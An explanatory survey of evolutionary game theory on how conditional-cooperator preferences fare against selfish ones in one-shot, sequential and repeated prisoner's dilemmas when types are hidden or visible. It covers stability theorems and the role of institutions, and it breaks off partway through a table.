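# How cooperative preferences evolve in prisoner's dilemmas when they are hidden, and what institutions can do about it

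## What is the game, who plays it, and what evolves?

Preference evolution is a branch of game theory about where people's preferences come from. Economists have developed most of it, with some help from biologists. They treat preferences, including moral ones, as traits that people pass on to their children or to those who imitate them, and they study which traits spread when their carriers interact. A preference for cooperation is hard to explain because someone who enjoys fair dealing can lose out to someone who does not, especially when neither can tell what the other is like. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied such problems with a few small games, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the newer work is about what an institution could do for cooperators who cannot recognise each other.

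### One dilemma, three forms

Suppose two traders agree to swap parcels by post. Each can send the promised goods, which counts as cooperating, or an empty box, which counts as defecting. What a trader gains depends on both parcels:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Any four payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. A trader who sends an empty box gets 5 instead of 3 if his partner sends goods, and 1 instead of 0 if his partner also sends an empty box. A trader who cares only about gain therefore defects whatever he expects the other to do, and two such traders end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

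In the simultaneous form, both traders post on the same day. Neither can react to the other, so each acts on a guess. Ao and Wu (2026) use this form in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* to model people who act through AI agents.

In the sequential form, one trader posts his parcel first, and the other opens it before packing her own. She knows what he did, but he has to guess how she will respond, and his result depends on her response. Holdahl and Wu (2023), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, use this form. Their game randomly pairs two people, who are equally likely to move first and play only one round together. Neither reputation nor fear of revenge can therefore make a second mover cooperate, so she returns cooperation only if she prefers to.

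In the repeated form, the same two traders swap every month and remember what happened. It matters a great deal whether they know when the swaps will end. Suppose both know that the tenth swap is the last, and each knows that the other cares only about gain. The tenth swap is then an ordinary single dilemma, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first swap. If the end is uncertain, this argument has no last round to start from. Theorists describe this case with a continuation probability δ, the chance that the game goes on for another round. With δ = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, but the traders never know that they have reached the last one, so defecting now may always lead to losses later.

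### What people gain and what they want

The numbers in the table are material payoffs, meaning what a player gains in money, goods or, in the biological reading, offspring. Theorists use utility to measure what the player cares about, which may be different. In Huck and Oechssler's (1998) *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, people make decisions based only on utility, but only material payoff affects how well their type does in evolution.

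The models have two types of player. A selfish player's utility equals her material payoff. A conditional cooperator's utility does too, except that when both players cooperate, she gets a psychological benefit b on top of the material payoff of 3.

| Outcome for the player | Material payoff, either type | Utility, selfish type | Utility, conditional cooperator | The same with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
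| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + b | 6 |
| She cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the second mover is a conditional cooperator. If the parcel she opens holds goods, she gets a utility of R + b from sending goods back and T from cheating, so she cooperates when b exceeds T − R, which is 2 here. With b = 3, she compares 6 with 5 and sends the goods. If the parcel is empty, she gets 0 from sending goods and 1 from sending an empty box, so she sends an empty box. Her cooperation is conditional because she gets no extra utility from cooperating with someone who cheated her. A selfish second mover defects in both cases.

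With b = 1, cooperating would be worth 4 to her and cheating 5, so she would cheat like anyone else. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt use a similar threshold in *From Teleology to Evolution*. In their game of trust, one player may entrust something to another, who then either rewards the trust or exploits it. The second player has a conscience of variable strength, which affects conduct only if it is strong enough to outweigh the profit from exploitation. From here on, b is always larger than T − R. Experimenters have found people who cooperate on this condition, though Ao and Wu point out that the evidence does not settle whether these people's utility has this particular form.

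### A loop of three steps

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari set out the method behind all these models, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. People's preferences guide how they play, how they play determines their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences become more common. The next generation repeats the process with a changed mix of preferences. The approach is indirect because a preference can spread only through the behavior it leads to. As Güth and Kliemt (1998) stress in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, nobody in the model aims at evolutionary success, even though it depends on what people choose. Preferences need not be inherited genetically. Huck and Oechssler also allow for upbringing, in which children take their values from parents or peers.

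The type with the higher average utility can shrink in a single turn of the loop. Suppose that b = 3 in the simultaneous dilemma, that 60 people in 100 are conditional cooperators who cooperate, that the other 40 are selfish and defect, and that everyone meets partners at random. A conditional cooperator gains 3 in six meetings out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average material payoff of 1.8. A selfish player gains 5 in six meetings and 1 in four, for an average of 3.4. The conditional cooperator's average utility is higher, at 3.6, because she values mutual cooperation at 6, while the selfish player's is still 3.4. Under Holdahl and Wu's growth rule, each group multiplies by its average material payoff. The 60 conditional cooperators become 108 and the 40 selfish players become 136, so the share of conditional cooperators, written x in the models, falls from 60 per cent to about 44 per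 cent in one generation.

Older evolutionary models leave preferences out. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) explains that in these models nature programmes each individual to use a certain strategy, and the strategies compete. Models in which preferences evolve can give a different result, as Huck and Oechssler show with a game in which a proposer divides a sum of 2 with a responder. The proposer either splits it evenly or keeps all but a small amount ε. The responder accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Some responders are vengeful and enjoy refusing the small offer. In the version with evolving preferences, proposers know how many vengeful people there are and adjust their offers. A responder who refuses ε loses very little, while the proposer loses a great deal, so in groups smaller than 2/ε (fewer than 20 people if ε is 0.1) the vengeful do better than the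 rest, and in the long run nearly every offer is fair.

With programmed strategies the result reverses, and nearly every offer is unfair. While all proposers are fair, a responder who would accept anything does just as well as one who would reject an unfair offer, so responders who accept anything can become common by chance. Once there are enough of them, greedy proposers spread. Fair offers return less easily than in the other version, because programmed proposers cannot change their offers when more responders reject unfair ones, so a mutant who makes fair offers has to appear first.

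The choice of method does not always matter this much. Berninghaus and colleagues analyzed their trust game in four stages, ranging from players who deliberately choose even their own conscience to players who choose nothing, and found broadly similar results at every stage.

Models of preference evolution usually assume that behaviour changes much faster than preferences do. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, explains that a person can switch to a better action almost immediately, whereas the mix of preferences shifts only as members of the population are gradually replaced. Modellers therefore let behaviour settle completely for the present mix of types before they move the mix by a small step. This simplification is more plausible for values that people absorb in childhood than for tastes they pick up from friends in a month. Sandholm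 shows that, under this assumption, a slow and smooth change in preferences can make behaviour change suddenly in games where people gain by acting alike.

### Hidden types, equilibrium and stability

Under incomplete information, players know the share of each type in the population but not their partner's type. A trader may know that 60 people in 100 are conditional cooperators, but not whether her partner is one. Under complete information, she could see her partner's preferences and adjust her behaviour to them. Güth and Yaari assume that players can recognise one another's preferences, as does *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025). Huck and Oechssler doubt that people can usually do this, since anyone who would gain by seeming vengeful has a reason to pretend. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, Tu and Juang (2018)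 model an intermediate case, in which a player sees her partners' preferences with some probability and otherwise knows only the shares.

What will people do when they know only the shares? The standard answer starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player would want to depart alone. Two selfish traders who both defect are in one. A Bayesian equilibrium carries the idea over to hidden types: each type does what is best by its own utility, given the shares and given what every type does. In the simultaneous dilemma the selfish always defect. If the other conditional cooperators cooperate, a conditional cooperator who joins them can expect a utility of x(R + b) + (1 − x)S, against xT + (1 − x)P if she defects. Cooperating is at least as good when

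x ≥ (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 1/(b − 1), which is one half for b = 3, the value Ao and Wu use in their illustration. At a share of 60 per cent, she expects 3.6 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, so she cooperates. One generation later the share is 44 per cent, and a player who likes mutual cooperation just as much defects, because she expects about 2.7 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting. A player with a stronger liking will cooperate at a lower share, and at b = 5 one quarter is enough. Ao and Wu add that universal defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the shares. If everyone expects empty boxes, even a population made up entirely of conditional cooperators will send them.

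For the sequential dilemma, Holdahl and Wu use a stricter notion, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, under which a response must still be the player's best one when he has to make it. A selfish second mover cannot win trust by promising to return cooperation, because once he has the goods he prefers to send nothing in return.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, it earns more on average than any rare alternative. Defection is stable in the one-shot dilemma because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while they get about 1. Cooperation is not stable, since a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while they get 3. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, apply a demanding version of this test to preferences. The established type must earn strictly more than the newcomers in every Bayesian equilibrium, so long as the newcomers are few enough.

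Unlike different fixed strategies, different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. A few conditional cooperators in a large selfish population expect no cooperation, so they defect and earn 1, like everyone else. They neither spread nor die out. The selfish type is therefore not stable against them by the strict definition, even though it is in no danger from them. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that, more generally, no type can be stable against all the others where enough different types are possible, because some newcomers will always behave just as the established type does.

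Stability describes only whether a population at rest stays there. To predict which way a population moves otherwise, modellers assume payoff-driven selection, in which the type with the higher average material payoff gains share. Conditional cooperators average 1.8 against the other type's 3.4, so they lose share. Holdahl and Wu's rule determines how much they lose in a generation. Ao and Wu assume only the direction of change, and they do not specify even that when different equilibria favour different types.

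### What counts as an institution

Holdahl and Wu borrow a broad definition of an institution from Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier: a mechanism through which a society defines its choices and carries them out. For the dilemma, it is enough to think of a body or rule that changes who meets whom, what people know about each other, or what an action costs. A guild whose members swap parcels only with each other changes who meets whom, and a public list of traders who have sent empty boxes changes what people know. A fine of 3 for every empty box changes what defecting costs, so that cheating a cooperator brings 2, less than the 3 from dealing fairly. The officials of a guild or a court cannot tell who is a cooperator any better than other traders can, so they cannot simply put the cooperators together. They can, however, set a price of entry that only cooperators find worth paying, which economists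 call screening.

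## Why do cooperative preferences lose ground when nobody can see them?

Conditional cooperators do very well in the sequential dilemma if everyone can see who they are. Holdahl and Wu analyse that case first, then hide the types and change nothing else. The comparison shows how much of the cooperators' success depends on what the first mover knows.

### When traders can see each other's preferences

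A first mover who knows his partner's type can predict her reply. If she is a conditional cooperator, sending goods brings him 3 and an empty box 1, so even a selfish first mover sends the goods. Nobody sends any to a selfish partner. The second mover's type alone decides what happens:

| First mover | Second mover | Outcome | Material payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Both cooperate | 3 |
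| Conditional cooperator | Selfish | Both defect | 1 |
| Selfish | Conditional cooperator | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Selfish | Selfish | Both defect | 1 |

A conditional cooperator gets 3 from every meeting with her own kind. With a selfish partner she gets 3 if she moves second and 1 if she moves first, for an average of 2. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, she averages 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, over all meetings. A selfish player averages 2 with conditional cooperators and 1 with other selfish players, so she averages 1 + x overall. The conditional cooperator is therefore ahead by exactly 1, or (R − P)/2 in general, whatever the value of x.

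Conditional cooperators do better than selfish players only when they move second, because they receive goods while selfish players receive empty boxes. The two types gain the same when they move first, since they treat each partner alike. Conditional cooperators lose nothing here by never cheating, because nobody gives a known cheat the chance to cheat. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, connect such results with Thomas Schelling's older point that a person can gain from a commitment if others know about it.

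Conditional cooperators have the same payoff lead whatever their share of the population, so they can spread from any starting number. If they are 1 per cent of the population, their average payoff is 2.01, compared with 1.01 for everyone else. Under Holdahl and Wu's growth rule, their share then nearly doubles in one generation and keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

### When the first mover has to guess

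Hiding the types changes nothing for second movers, who have already opened the parcel when they decide. The first mover now has to rely on the shares. If he sends an empty box he gets 1 for certain, because both types reply to an empty box with another. If he sends goods he gets 3 with probability x and 0 otherwise. A selfish first mover therefore cooperates when 3x is at least 1, or in general when

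x ≥ (P − S) / (R − S) = 1/3.

A conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at R + b, so she is willing to try it when fewer people will respond in kind:

x ≥ (P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1/6 for b = 3.

In the simultaneous dilemma, she needed the share of cooperators to be one half, because by defecting she could gain 5 if the other player cooperated. A first mover who defects in the sequential game has no chance of that gain, so defecting is less attractive.

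The two thresholds divide the possible populations into three regions, in which the types have these average material payoffs:

| Share x | Who cooperates as first mover | Conditional cooperator | Selfish player | Selfish lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or more | Everyone | 1.5 + 1.5x | 2.5 + 1.5x | 1 |
| From 1/6 to just under 1/3 | Conditional cooperators only | 0.5 + 2.5x | 1 + 2x | (1 − x)/2 |
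| Below 1/6 | Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top region, both types send goods when they move first, so they do equally well in that role. When they move second, they always receive goods. The conditional cooperator returns them and gets 3, while the selfish player keeps them and gets 5. Each moves second half the time, so the selfish player is ahead by (T − R)/2 = 1 on average. The conditional cooperator led by the same amount when types were visible.

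In the middle region, conditional cooperators lose as first movers as well as second movers. As second movers they still forgo the profit from cheating, but they now receive goods only from each other, so this loss is 2x. As first movers they keep sending goods even though the average return, 3x, is less than the 1 they would get by sending an empty box, as selfish players now do. This second loss is 1 − 3x, and half the sum of the two losses gives the (1 − x)/2 in the table. With x at one quarter, for example, a conditional cooperator averages 1.125 and a selfish player 1.5.

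Below one sixth, everyone sends an empty box when moving first, and everyone gets 1. The two types would still respond differently to a parcel of goods, but none arrives, so selection favors neither type. Holdahl and Wu show that all steady states with both types present lie in this region. This holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S.

Suppose again that 60 people in 100 are conditional cooperators with b = 3. Under the same growth rule, their share falls to 51 per cent after one generation, then to 42, 33, 25, 20 and finally 15 per cent, where it stays. The final share depends on the starting share, and a population that started at 10 per cent would have stayed there.

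A larger b hurts the people who have it. It keeps conditional cooperators trusting when fewer partners are trustworthy, though it does not change what anyone gains from a given exchange. With b = 7, the lower threshold is one tenth. The conditional cooperators' share, which would have settled at 15 per cent, then falls for two more generations, to 11 and then 7 per cent. They would keep a larger share if they cared less about cooperation, so long as b stayed above 2.

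Holdahl and Wu acknowledge that their result without an institution follows what Güth and Kliemt found in 1998 for a game of trust. There too, trustworthy players spread if others can recognise them and decline if others cannot, but the decline stops at a different point. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, point out that a first mover's own conscience has no effect on whether he trusts, because conscience matters only to someone who could exploit another's trust. All first movers therefore stop trusting at the same share of trustworthy players, which is one third if mutual gain is worth 3, no trust 1 and exploited trust 0. In Holdahl and Wu's dilemma the share can fall further because conditional cooperators also enjoy mutual cooperation when they move first.

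Even the remaining cooperators are safe only if nobody makes mistakes. In *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) consider first movers who occasionally trust by accident. Untrustworthy players earn more from these accidents because they exploit the trust instead of rewarding it, so trustworthy players still die out, though much more slowly. Similarly, if one first mover in a hundred sends goods by mistake in the parcel game, selfish players earn 0.01 more than cooperators, and the cooperators' share takes about eighty generations to halve from 15 per cent.

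### The imitation argument

The arithmetic above depends on one game and one kind of cooperative preference, but a short proof shows that selfish players do at least as well as the other type in any game, whatever the other type's preferences.

In any equilibrium, a selfish player's average material payoff is at least as high as a conditional cooperator's. A conditional cooperator follows some plan for what to send if she moves first and how to respond to goods or an empty box. A selfish player could follow the same plan. Her partners would come from the same population and treat her the same way, because they could not tell the difference, and each action would have the same material consequences for her. She would therefore earn the same average material payoff. Since she cares only about that payoff and in equilibrium uses the plan that maximizes it, she must earn at least as much as the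 conditional cooperator.

The proof needs three premises:

- Types are hidden. If partners could see that the imitator was selfish, they would not send her goods.
- Both types face the same distribution of partners. Random matching in a large population ensures this.
- Both types face the same prices. Any fee, fine or reward must depend on what a player does and be the same for everyone who does it.

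A cooperative preference can beat selfishness only if at least one of these conditions fails. For example, the second fails when people tend to meet their own kind. Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that a mixture of selfishness and morality, which they call *homo moralis*, is stable in that case.

The conclusion is "at least M", so the two types can tie. They tie whenever the cooperator's plan is also materially best, as it is when cooperators make up less than one sixth of the population. Her plan is then to send an empty box if she goes first and to return goods if she receives any. The second part doesn't lower her payoff because she never receives any goods. Cooperative preferences can therefore survive where they don't affect behaviour, but selection doesn't increase their share. If chance raised it above one sixth, cooperators would start sending goods first again, and selection would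 push their share back down.

Ties also occur in coordination games, where players gain by choosing the same action. In one example from Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey, one of two actions is better for both players. If everyone already chooses it, someone committed to that action does exactly as well as a selfish player. Selfish preferences then fail the strict test of stability, but no new preference is sure to do better.

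### How far the result extends

Several theorems from the early 2000s cover much wider classes of games and preferences. They concern slightly different questions, and it matters whether a result is about behaviour or preferences.

In *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) model people matched at random to play a game whose payoffs represent evolutionary fitness, which need not be what the players care about. Under selection by fitness, an overall pattern of play can last only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, just as if everyone cared only about fitness. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this means that everyone defects.

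A population can be in a Nash equilibrium of the material game without everyone being selfish. In the sequential dilemma, for example, this is true when all first movers defect and a few people would return cooperation. With weak additional assumptions about the evolutionary process, Ely and Yilankaya show that play must also be a perfect equilibrium, meaning one that survives a small chance of mistakes. A willingness to return goods does not survive, because it loses 2 every time someone sends goods by accident. The stricter result therefore rules out the hidden cooperators that the basic one allows, much as accidental trust eliminates them in Güth and Kliemt's model.

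*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies how the preferences themselves evolve in a society divided into subgroups that interact. It also assumes payoff-driven selection. If types are hidden and there are many subgroups, preferences for one's own material payoff are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that a population close to purely selfish returns to being purely selfish. In a large set of environments, though not all, these preferences are also globally stable, so the population becomes purely selfish from other starting points too. The number of subgroups matters because, when there are only a few, one person's type noticeably changes the mix that the others face, so we can no longer assume that everyone has the same distribution of partners.

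Alger and Weibull show that in a very large population with random matching and hidden types, selfishness is stable against every type that is "behaviorally distinct" from it, and every such type is unstable. A type is distinct if, when everyone else plays a selfish equilibrium, its members never choose anything a selfish player could choose. An unconditional cooperator in the one-shot dilemma is distinct because she cooperates among defectors. A conditional cooperator defects among defectors, so she is not distinct, and the theorem does not imply that selfish players will drive her out.

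*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, is the most general treatment. It covers finite two-player games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, and it allows every possible preference over the outcomes. A population is stable if all its types earn the same and a few newcomers can neither earn more than the existing types nor change their behaviour much. When types are hidden, stable play has to be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and any strict equilibrium, in which a player who departs alone does worse, can be stable. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the simultaneous dilemma, so it can be stable.

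When types are visible, by contrast, stable play has to be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would bring more if both players used it. Mutual defection fails this test, since 3 each is better than 1 each. For example, a few conditional cooperators, who defect against selfish players and cooperate with each other, might enter a selfish population playing the simultaneous dilemma. They get 1 from most meetings, like everybody else, and 3 whenever they meet one another. If they are 1 per cent of the population, they average 1.02 against the others' 1. Selfish players cannot share in this gain because the newcomers can see what they are. Mutual cooperation can be stable when types are visible, according to Alger and Weibull's account of the theorem.

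### When people know something about some partners

Real traders usually fall between these extremes. Güth and colleagues divide first movers into an informed group, who pay to learn the second mover's type for certain, and an uninformed group, who know only how common each type is. Whether trustworthiness spreads depends on how many first movers are informed.

Their calculation also applies to the parcel game. Suppose x is above one third, so that uninformed first movers send goods to everyone. A conditional cooperator moving second gets 3 from every first mover, while a selfish second mover gets 5 from the uninformed but only 1 from the informed. The conditional cooperator therefore does better if more than (T − R)/(T − P), or one half, of first movers are informed. If uninformed first movers send nothing, conditional cooperators have an advantage as long as any first movers are informed,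 because the informed send goods only to conditional cooperators.

Informed people have to pay to check whether a partner is trustworthy. If nearly everyone is trustworthy, that money is wasted, so the informed lose out to people who trust blindly, and cheating becomes profitable again. Checking also isn't worth the money when almost nobody is trustworthy, because the informed hardly ever find anyone to trust. When being informed is an inherited trait, Güth and colleagues find that the shares of informed and trustworthy people keep circling a resting point without settling there.

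The population does settle when people can choose whether to pay to check if someone is trustworthy. Güth and Kliemt found two stable outcomes in this case, provided that checking is cheap and reliable enough. In one, nobody is trustworthy. In the other, trustworthy people live alongside a number of cheats, but the population reaches this mixture only if it starts with enough trustworthy people. In 2004, Güth and Kliemt thought that eBay had been lucky to start with enough of them. They also expected fraud to increase, because buyers who assumed that most sellers were honest would not bother to check.

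Dekel and his co-authors, like Tu and Juang later, assume that players sometimes see a partner's preferences without giving up any payoff to do so. When the probability of seeing them is close to 1, stable play in which nobody randomizes must still be efficient. A strict equilibrium can become unstable even when the probability is only slightly above 0. Tu and Juang, who extend the analysis to matches between several populations, give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive probability.

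A numerical case shows how so little information can be enough. Let everyone in the simultaneous dilemma be selfish, and let each player recognise the partner's type one time in ten, independently of whether the partner recognises hers. A few conditional cooperators arrive who cooperate only when they recognise one of their own. With selfish partners they defect and get 1, so they lose nothing. When two of them meet, there are three possibilities:

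| Who recognises whom | Chance | Average material payoff to the pair's members |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognise each other | 1% | 3 |
| Only one recognises the other | 18% | 2.5 (one gets 0, the other 5) |
| Neither does | 81% | 1 |

The newcomers average 1.29 in these meetings, more than the 1 that selfish players get, so defection is not stable against them. But if they are 1 per cent of the population, their overall lead is only about 0.003, and they may take a very long time to spread.

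The newcomers also need a very strong taste for cooperation. When a conditional cooperator recognises another, she knows that the other will probably not recognise her and will therefore defect. She expects (3 + b)/10 if she cooperates and 1.4 if she defects, so b has to be at least 11. With b = 3, she would cooperate only if recognition worked at least half the time. The theorem applies even when recognition is very unlikely because it allows preferences of any strength.

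How accurately players recognize each other's preferences also matters. In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) replaces rare but reliable observation of a partner's preferences with a signal that may be wrong. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable again, no matter how often players receive it. Cooperators therefore benefit less from a vague impression of every partner than from certain knowledge of a few.

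### What may players see, and which newcomers may appear?

Critics have long complained that the results of these models are built into the modeller's assumptions. In 2001 Larry Samuelson, as Tu and Juang report, called the approach incomplete because its striking results all relied on perfectly visible preferences and most models compared only a few convenient types. Visibility is the harder problem, because assuming it rules out the pretence that Huck and Oechssler worried about. Dekel and his co-authors answered part of the criticism by allowing all preferences and varying the chance of recognition, but their model also sets that chance from outside, so players cannot evolve a better disguise.

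The choice of types has misled modellers before. Alger and Weibull recount that in 1998 Helmut Bester and Werner Güth modelled people who could see how much weight others gave to a partner's payoff, with weights ranging from selfishness to altruism. Bester and Güth concluded that selfishness was stable in games where one player does less when the other does more. Two later papers pointed out that this was only because the model left out spiteful types. Once those were allowed, spite was stable, because a spiteful player does less, her partner makes up for it by doing more, and she gains.

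In a recent paper on the prisoner's dilemma, *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, players can see each other's types, and they differ in how much weight they give the other's material payoff relative to their own. With the standard payoffs, a player cooperates with a cooperator if this weight is above (T − R)/(T − S), or 0.4, and with a defector if it is above (P − S)/(T − S), or 0.2. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator therefore also lets defectors exploit her, so no weight produces a conditional cooperator. For some weight to do so, T − R must be smaller than P − S. In the paper's simulations, which set T at 5, cooperation evolved once R was above 4. Holdahl and Wu's cooperators spread at R = 3 when types are visible because they have a different kind of preference, which gives them a bonus only if both sides cooperate.

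If types are perfectly visible and the modeller can choose freely among preferences, the theory may predict very little. Herold and Kuzmics subtitled an early version of their paper on this case "Almost anything is stable". When types are hidden, the results depend much less on which preferences the modeller chooses, because the imitation argument applies to any preference the modeller proposes. But they do depend on types being completely hidden, as the case where types are recognised one time in ten shows.

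DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object to a different restriction, the usual assumption in models of preference evolution that people always play an equilibrium given what they want. This assumption artificially limits the strategies people can use. A trader might want only money and still follow a fixed rule of returning goods for goods. If others could see her rule, they would trust her as readily as someone who enjoys fair dealing, and she would gain just as much. The success of visible cooperators therefore explains why people would return cooperation, but not why they would come to like it. When types are hidden, neither kind of trader does well, because returning goods reduces her material payoff by 2 whether she does it by rule or with pleasure.

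## Does repeating the game save cooperative preferences?

In the models so far, each pair trades only once. Many real traders deal with the same people for years, and the prospect of losing a good partner can keep even a selfish person honest. Repetition therefore explains a lot of cooperation, but whether it also helps people who like cooperating depends largely on what the players know about the end of the game.

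### When nobody knows which swap is the last

Suppose two selfish traders play the simultaneous dilemma every month, with continuation probability δ. Each plans to send goods until the other sends an empty box, and to send only empty boxes after that. If both follow this plan, each gains R in every round. A pair plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so each can expect R/(1 − δ) in total. A trader who cheats in the first round gains T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Honest dealing is at least as good when

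δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, honest dealing brings 30 on average and cheating at the start brings 14. At δ = 0.25, most pairs trade only once, and cheating brings more, 5.33 compared with 4. The comparison is the same in every later round because the game is always equally likely to continue, so a trader who has no reason to cheat in the first round has none later.

*Cooperation as a Transmitted Cultural Trait* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2004) notes that economists have known since Friedman's 1971 work that selfish players can sustain cooperation in this way. But if each trader expects only empty boxes from the other, neither has a reason to send goods, however high δ is.

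The traders may also include some conditional cooperators. If δ is at least one half and everyone follows the plan above, selfish traders send goods because they fear losing their partners, and conditional cooperators send them because they enjoy the exchange. At δ = 0.9, both types gain 30 on average, which is one of the ties that the imitation argument allows. In the one-shot sequential game, the types tied only once cooperators had become so rare that nobody sent goods first, whereas here they tie while everybody sends goods. Because the types gain equally, selection still doesn't make the cooperative preference more common. If one trader in a hundred has it, selection will not raise that share.

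This protection lasts only as long as relationships do. Suppose people start to move house more often and δ falls below one half. Selfish traders now cheat in the first round. If conditional cooperators still follow the plan, the selfish lead per pairing is

x[(T − R) − δ(T − P)] / (1 − δ) + (1 − x)(P − S).

When 60 of 100 players are conditional cooperators, the selfish players' lead is 1.2 at δ = 0.25, compared with 1.6 when pairs never meet again. Some repetition therefore reduces the cooperators' disadvantage, but repetition removes it only when there is enough to make the selfish behave like cooperators.

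### How a small doubt keeps selfish players honest

If two selfish traders both know that the tenth swap is the last, they will reason backward from it and send empty boxes from the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found this result disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of such a game. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they kept both players rational and selfish but gave one a small doubt about the other.

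She thinks there is a probability q that he can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. If he ever fails to return her cooperation, she will know that he is selfish. The backward reasoning then applies to all the remaining rounds, and both get 1 in each. As long as he keeps copying her, she cannot rule out tit-for-tat.

She also has a good reason to keep sending goods. Suppose she sends them until he cheats and then stops permanently. Compared with mutual defection, she gains 2 a round if he really plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 in total if he does not. With n rounds left, her expected gain is therefore at least 2qn − 1, which is 3 when q is 10 per cent and n is 20. Her possible gain grows with the number of rounds, while her possible loss stays the same. If he copies her, he does almost as well as she does, so when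 enough rounds remain he would rather keep up the pretence than take a single payoff of 5.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on q but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs, their formula implies that he is certain to copy her while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, or 62 if q is 10 per cent. In a game of a thousand rounds, he would therefore keep up the pretence for more than nine hundred. They add that these limits are loose, and mention a case in which defection should occur only in the last round.

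Doubt about whether a player is selfish can sustain cooperation even when it is indirect. One player may know that her partner is selfish, as long as he is not sure that she knows. He then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling her, and she acts as if he had succeeded because she benefits too. Doubt about the length of the game can also sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds can be enough for selfish players to cooperate.

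Tit-for-tat is a rule of conduct, and no preference over the outcomes of single rounds would make a rational player always follow it. Kreps and colleagues therefore add a second model, in which each player thinks the other may be the conditional cooperator of the earlier sections, who enjoys mutual cooperation more than cheating. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, in which players take any defection as proof of selfishness, but it is more fragile in two ways.

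Cooperation now requires each player to be unsure whether the other is selfish. If everyone knows that one player is selfish, everyone knows that she will defect in the last round. Even a conditional cooperator will then defect against her in that round, so she gains nothing by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is also only one of the possible equilibria, as it is when the dilemma is played once. Someone who plays tit-for-tat sends goods in the first round whatever he expects, whereas a conditional cooperator sends goods only if she thinks her partner may do so too.

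### The last round decides who spreads

In *Public Good Contributions, Signalling, and the Evolution of Trust*, Joel Guttman asks why two selfish, rational people would suspect each other of being anything else. A simple answer is that they come from a population in which some people really do reciprocate. This explanation requires that the reciprocators survive alongside the people who imitate them.

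Two rounds are enough to show the difficulty. Randomly matched pairs play the simultaneous dilemma twice, and neither player can see the other's type. A share x of the players are reciprocators, who cooperate in round one and then copy their partner's first move. The rest are selfish and always defect in round two because it is the last round. If all the other selfish players cooperate in round one, should a selfish player do the same?

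| Partner | Cooperate, then defect | Defect twice | Effect of cooperating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | R + T = 8 | T + P = 6 | gains R − P = 2 |
| Selfish | R + P = 4 | T + P = 6 | loses T − R = 2 |

A selfish trader should send goods in round one if x(R − P) is at least (1 − x)(T − R), where x is the share of reciprocators, which here requires x to be at least one half. With 60 reciprocators in 100, everyone sends goods in round one, so a stranger watching that round could not tell who was selfish.

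In round two the types part. A reciprocator gets 3 from her own kind and 0 from the selfish, while a selfish player gets 5 and 1. The selfish player is therefore ahead by

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) = 1 + x,

which is 1.6 when x is 60 per cent. That is exactly her lead in a single simultaneous dilemma between cooperators and defectors. The extra round has given everyone another 3 and left the cooperators' disadvantage as it was.

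As the reciprocators lose share, the selfish have less reason to pose as one of them. When x is between one third and one half, only some selfish players cooperate in round one, and when it is below one third none do. The average material payoffs over both rounds are as follows:

| Share x | Selfish players in round one | Reciprocator | Selfish player | Selfish lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or more | All cooperate | 3 + 3x | 4 + 4x | 1 + x |
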